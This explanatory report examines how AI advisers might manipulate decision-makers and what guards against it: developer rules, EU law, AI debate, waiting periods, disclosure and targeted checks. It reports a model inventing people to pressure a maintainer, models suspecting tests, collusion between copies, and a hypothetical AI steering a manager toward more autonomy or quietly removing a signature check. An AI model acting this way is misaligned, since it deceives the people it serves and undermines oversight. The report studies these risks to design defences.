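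OpenAI, by contrast, has dropped persuasion from the risks it tracks under its safety framework. The 2023 beta version listed persuasion as one of four tracked risks, which OpenAI graded from low to critical. The *Preparedness Framework* (2025) lists three: biological and chemical capabilities, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. OpenAI explained that it already prohibits the use of its products to manipulate political views and has safeguards to enforce this. Shyam Krishna of RAND Europe told Fortune (2025) that OpenAI might now treat persuasion as a wider social and regulatory issue instead of a core risk. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz objected in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0* that persuasion was no longer even among the research categories, the framework's lower tier.

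One argument for OpenAI's decision is that a threshold is easiest to apply when a company can name the catastrophe it is trying to prevent, whereas the harm from persuasion tends to be gradual and hard to trace. But a ban on political manipulation binds customers, and someone still has to measure AI's persuasive ability regularly to know when the ban is no longer enough. Linch argues that persuasion deserves far more action than it gets when it is treated as one of many risks to track.

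### Rules for the model's own behaviour

Developers also write down how their models should behave and train them to behave that way. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) describes the Model Spec as the company's formal framework for model behaviour. In an older edition, reposted on the Chinese programming site CSDN, OpenAI promises not to let anyone use its models for large-scale manipulation or to undermine human autonomy. The 2025 editions also had a rule, headed "Don't have an agenda", that barred the assistant from steering users towards aims of its own, including by concealing relevant facts or by emphasising some and leaving out others.

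In October 2026 OpenAI reorganised its Model Spec around five values, including honesty and transparency, and human agency. It explained in *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* that more capable models need judgment in situations their instructions don't cover.

Anthropic's constitution, published in January 2026, instructs its Claude models to change people's minds only by legitimate means, such as evidence, sound argument, and appeals to emotion that are accurate and relevant. It counts selective emphasis and true but misleading statements as deception. If Claude would not be comfortable disclosing how it is influencing someone, or expects the person to be upset on finding out, the constitution treats that as a warning sign of manipulation. This test is close to the one Jones and Bergen took from Susser, except that the model applies it in advance.

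Unlike Google's threshold and the ban on political manipulation, these rules cover the hardest version of the bill-paying case, in which every statement is true but the system leaves out the plan with a second signatory. But models don't always follow the rules. Six months after Anthropic published its constitution, Claude Mythos 5 invented people to pressure a software maintainer. Anthropic's newer models behaved much better in simulations, but they were also more likely to suspect they were being tested.

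A newer model can also behave worse than its predecessor. FAR.AI repeated its tests of whether models will argue for harmful positions on request, and reported in *Revisiting Frontier LLMs' Attempts to Persuade on Extreme Topics* that GPT and Claude models had improved while Gemini had worsened. These tests measured obedience to a user, so they provide little evidence about whether a model would promote its own plans.

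A model may also break a rule without recognising that it has. Mythos 5 repeatedly concluded that its target was simulated, and a system that always describes unsupervised work a little too favourably might sincerely report that it has no agenda. *Powerful misaligned AIs may be extremely persuasive, especially absent mitigations* raises a more general problem. If an AI is already trying to convince people of something false, its honesty training has already failed, so there is no clear reason to expect more of the same training to succeed. The post suggests alternatives such as examining an AI's internal workings for signs of deceptive intent, or rewarding it for confessing its lies. Rewards would work only if the AI believed that people would keep their promise, and only for statements it recognised as lies.

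### European law

The European Union's AI Act has banned some manipulative AI since February 2025. For the ban to apply, four things must be true:

1. The system uses subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques.
2. The aim or the effect is to distort someone's behaviour by appreciably impairing their ability to make an informed decision.
3. The person therefore makes a decision that they would not otherwise have made.
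4. The decision causes significant harm, or is reasonably likely to.

Companies that break the ban face fines of up to €35 million or 7% of their worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. Because the ban includes the words "or the effect", nobody has to prove what an AI's objective was. According to the Act's recitals, which explain how to read it, neither the system's provider nor the firm using the system needs to have intended the harm.

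The ban could well apply if the bill-paying system invents the auditor's approval and the firm then loses a large sum to fraud, but it probably doesn't apply if the system only leaves out the second plan. A court would have to decide whether an omission is a purposefully manipulative technique, and the firm's loss of £1,500 a year is hardly significant harm. Fifty such approvals might together give the AI a dangerous amount of control, but each would be a separate decision that looks harmless. The ban also depends on someone noticing, and the manager has no reason to complain. The Act does not apply to systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, the setting for some of the most consequential advice in *AI 2027*.

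The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, is a voluntary way for developers to show that they meet the AI Act's binding requirements. Developers of the most capable models who sign its safety chapter agree to assess four risks: harmful manipulation, loss of control, cyberattacks, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The code's description of manipulation includes targeting "high-stakes decision-makers" as well as large populations.

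However, the code describes manipulation as something a model enables, which suggests that a person is using the model to manipulate others. It places deception and power-seeking by the model itself under loss of control. An AI that wins approval for its own plan belongs in both categories, so a developer could assess each one properly and still overlook the combination. The code also commits developers who sign it to running tests, but different tests of this kind have ranked the same models very differently.

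### An AI that argues the other side

A decision-maker could have a second AI argue against an AI adviser, instead of trying to make the adviser honest. Irving, Christiano and Amodei proposed this in *AI safety via debate* in 2018, and researchers have studied it since. They reasoned that lying is harder than refuting a lie. A manager may be unable to audit a year of accounts, but could check three bills in minutes if an opposing AI pointed them out as fraudulent.

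Michael, Mahdi and colleagues (2023) tested the idea with human debaters in *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*. Judges answered questions about a long text that they could not read but the experts could. In some cases they talked to one expert, who argued for the wrong answer half the time. In others, two experts argued for opposite answers. Judges were right in 74% of cases with one expert and 84% with two, which is a reduction in errors of more than a third.

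Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024) then used language models as the debaters in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*. Without help, human judges chose the right answer 60% of the time and models acting as judges 48%, about the same as guessing. After reading a debate, people were right 88% of the time and models 76%. When the researchers optimised the debaters to be more persuasive, the judges became more accurate. Persuasive skill seems to have helped the debater arguing for the right answer more than its opponent.

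That is encouraging, but the setting was favourable. Each question had a correct answer, both debaters had the whole text, and a program marked which quotations were genuine. In *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024) tested debate on a wider range of tasks, with models as judges. Judges did better with debate than with a single adviser on every task. They also did better with debate than alone when the debaters had information they lacked, but otherwise the results were mixed.

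Debate between two opposed AI advisers can help people judge claims more accurately, though people with firm opinions are harder to help. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025) had people judge claims about COVID-19 and climate change after talking with either one AI adviser or two opposed ones. Debate raised accuracy by 4 to 10 percentage points over a single adviser. On the COVID-19 claims, the gain was 15.2 points among people with mainstream views and 4.7 points among sceptics who had started out wrong.

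The manager needs to learn about options nobody has mentioned, and no debate experiment has tested whether debate can reveal them. An opponent could point them out if it had the firm's accounts and were rewarded for finding alternatives.

Debate also fails if both advisers make the same mistake or pursue the same goal. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) compared many models in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*. On one set of tests, when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time. On questions with four options, unrelated wrong answers would match only a third of the time. More accurate models had more similar errors, even when different companies had made them.

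Suppose each reviewer has a 30% chance of noticing that a plan is missing. If *n* reviewers miss things for unrelated reasons, the chance that at least one notices is:

chance of noticing = 1 − 0.7ⁿ

If three reviewers each notice a problem 30% of the time, independently of one another, at least one of them will notice it 66% of the time. Three copies of one model with the same blind spot would still notice it only 30% of the time, but their agreement would look like confirmation. Adding a human reviewer who knows the business therefore helps more than adding another similar AI, even if the AI is better at the task on average.

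Misaligned AI systems might collude. *Powerful misaligned AIs* suggests making this harder by avoiding large memory stores shared by many copies of an AI across a government. Separate memories would prevent copies from using memory to pass messages, though copies with the same training might behave alike without communicating.

### How the decision is made

A firm could limit how much and how fast an AI writes. This is the only procedural limit that an experiment on AI persuasion has directly tested. The AI lost its lead over coached debaters when researchers held it to human speed and message length, although its conversations lasted almost as many turns (6.4 instead of 6.5).

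A limit that makes an AI only as persuasive as a champion debater still leaves it very persuasive. It also gives the manager less information about the plan. An AI office assistant could get around the limit by sending more messages, which the experiment prevented by stopping every conversation after ten turns. It would make more sense to let the AI write without limit to the people who check its case, and limit only what it writes to the person deciding.

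Indirect evidence supports waiting periods, because opinions drift back after a conversation. Suppose the manager rates automatic payment at 42 out of 100 and would approve anything above 50. A conversation with the AI adds 12.9 points, the average in the 2026 experiments, so the rating rises to 54.9 and the manager approves. If the firm's rules require a month's wait before the decision and 40% of the effect remains, the rating falls to 47.2 and the manager refuses.

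The calculation assumes that the AI does not raise the subject again. Survey participants stopped talking to the AI after their conversation, but the manager will talk to the assistant every day, so the rule would also have to stop it from arguing for its plan during the wait. Nobody has tested whether that works. Waiting also costs money when the plan is good, and a government that thinks it is in a race will be tempted to skip the wait.

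The effect of a waiting period also depends on what happens if the decision-maker does nothing. Many countries give people a few days to cancel a purchase from a door-to-door salesperson. In a 2014 article on these rules, the law professor Jeff Sovern reported that businesses said few of their customers ever cancelled. The sale stands unless the customer acts, and people usually don't. If an approval instead lapsed unless the manager gave it again a month later, this inertia would work against the persuader.

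Independent checkers with time and sources can catch false claims that a manager would miss. But they check what the AI wrote, so they are better at spotting approval from an auditor who doesn't exist than at noticing that the AI left out an alternative plan. Someone other than the AI should therefore list the alternatives before anyone reads its recommendation.

Someone other than the AI should also design any trial, so that the AI can't run it in a month when fraud is rare. Medicine offers some evidence for fixing the design in advance. *Likelihood of Null Effects of Large NHLBI Clinical Trials Has Increased over Time* (Kaplan and Irvin, 2015) examined large heart-disease trials funded by a US government institute. Of 30 trials published before 2000, 17 found a significant benefit from the treatment. Of 25 published after researchers had to register their main outcome in advance, only 2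 did. Other things changed over those years, but the drop suggests that being free to choose which outcomes to report had made many treatments look better than they were. The same rule could plausibly restrain an AI, but this is untested.

### Labels, warnings and training

Labels that identify AI-written text do little to reduce persuasion. In *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects*, Gallegos, Shani and colleagues (2025) showed 1,601 Americans an AI-written message about a public policy. They told some people that an AI wrote it, others that a human expert did, and the rest nothing. The messages moved opinions by 9.74 percentage points on average. Almost 95% of the people who saw a label believed it, but the labels did not significantly change how much the message persuaded them or how accurate they thought it was.

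Labeling the assistant as an AI could even backfire, because Tomaino and Jung found that people argue back less when they think they are talking to a chatbot. In any case, the manager already knows that the assistant is an AI, but doesn't know that it would benefit from the plan.

Disclosing that interest seems more promising, but it also has risks. In *The Dirt on Coming Clean*, Cain, Loewenstein and Moore (2005) asked people to estimate the value of coins in a jar with help from an adviser who could see it better. Some advisers earned more when the estimate was too high. Those who had to disclose this gave more inflated advice than those who didn't, perhaps because they felt they had given fair warning. Their listeners allowed for the bias, but not enough, and made worse estimates than listeners who got no disclosure. An AI might not react as people do, but a manager who hears "this plan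 would give me more freedom" may well also adjust too little.

Training people to recognise manipulation has had small effects. *Psychological inoculation improves resilience against misinformation on social media* (Roozenbeek, van der Linden and colleagues, 2022) tested short videos that explain techniques such as emotional language and false dilemmas. Viewers who saw the videos as YouTube advertisements became about 5% better at recognising the techniques. Such training would help little against an AI that relies on facts.

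Training can also make people more suspicious in general. Modirrousta-Galian and Higham (2023) reanalysed studies of games that teach people to spot fake news. They found that players became more inclined to call any item false, but no better at telling true news from false. A manager trained in this way would reject more good plans as well as more bad ones.

### What distrust costs

If an AI usually gives good advice, checking all of it can cost more than it saves. Suppose it makes 100 recommendations in a year. Of these, 95 are good and gain the firm £1,000 each, and 5 are bad and cost it £5,000 each. A check costs £100, stops 60% of the bad recommendations, and wrongly rejects 10% of the good ones. Suppose also that all the bad ones are among 20 that would give the AI more freedom to act:

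| The manager's policy | Good advice followed | Bad advice followed | Cost of checks | Net gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ignore the AI | 0 | 0 | £0 | £0 |
| Follow everything | 95 | 5 | £0 | £70,000 |
| Check everything | 85.5 | 2 | £10,000 | £65,500 |
| Check only the 20 | 93.5 | 2 | £2,000 | £81,500 |

Checking everything is slightly worse here than trusting the AI completely, mainly because it loses nine or ten good ideas. If a bad recommendation costs £20,000 instead of £5,000, trusting the AI completely loses the firm £5,000 a year, while checking everything gains it £35,500. Checking only the 20 is best in both cases, and gains £51,500 at the higher cost. A sensible firm would therefore concentrate its checks on decisions that give the AI more freedom or are hard to reverse, and let the AI make routine choices, such as the stationery supplier, unsupervised.

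This works only if the manager can tell which 20 recommendations those are. A request to pay bills without a signature is easy to recognise. It is harder to notice that a proposed change of accounting software would also remove the step where signatures are recorded, so an AI trying to avoid the checks would have reason to propose the software change instead.
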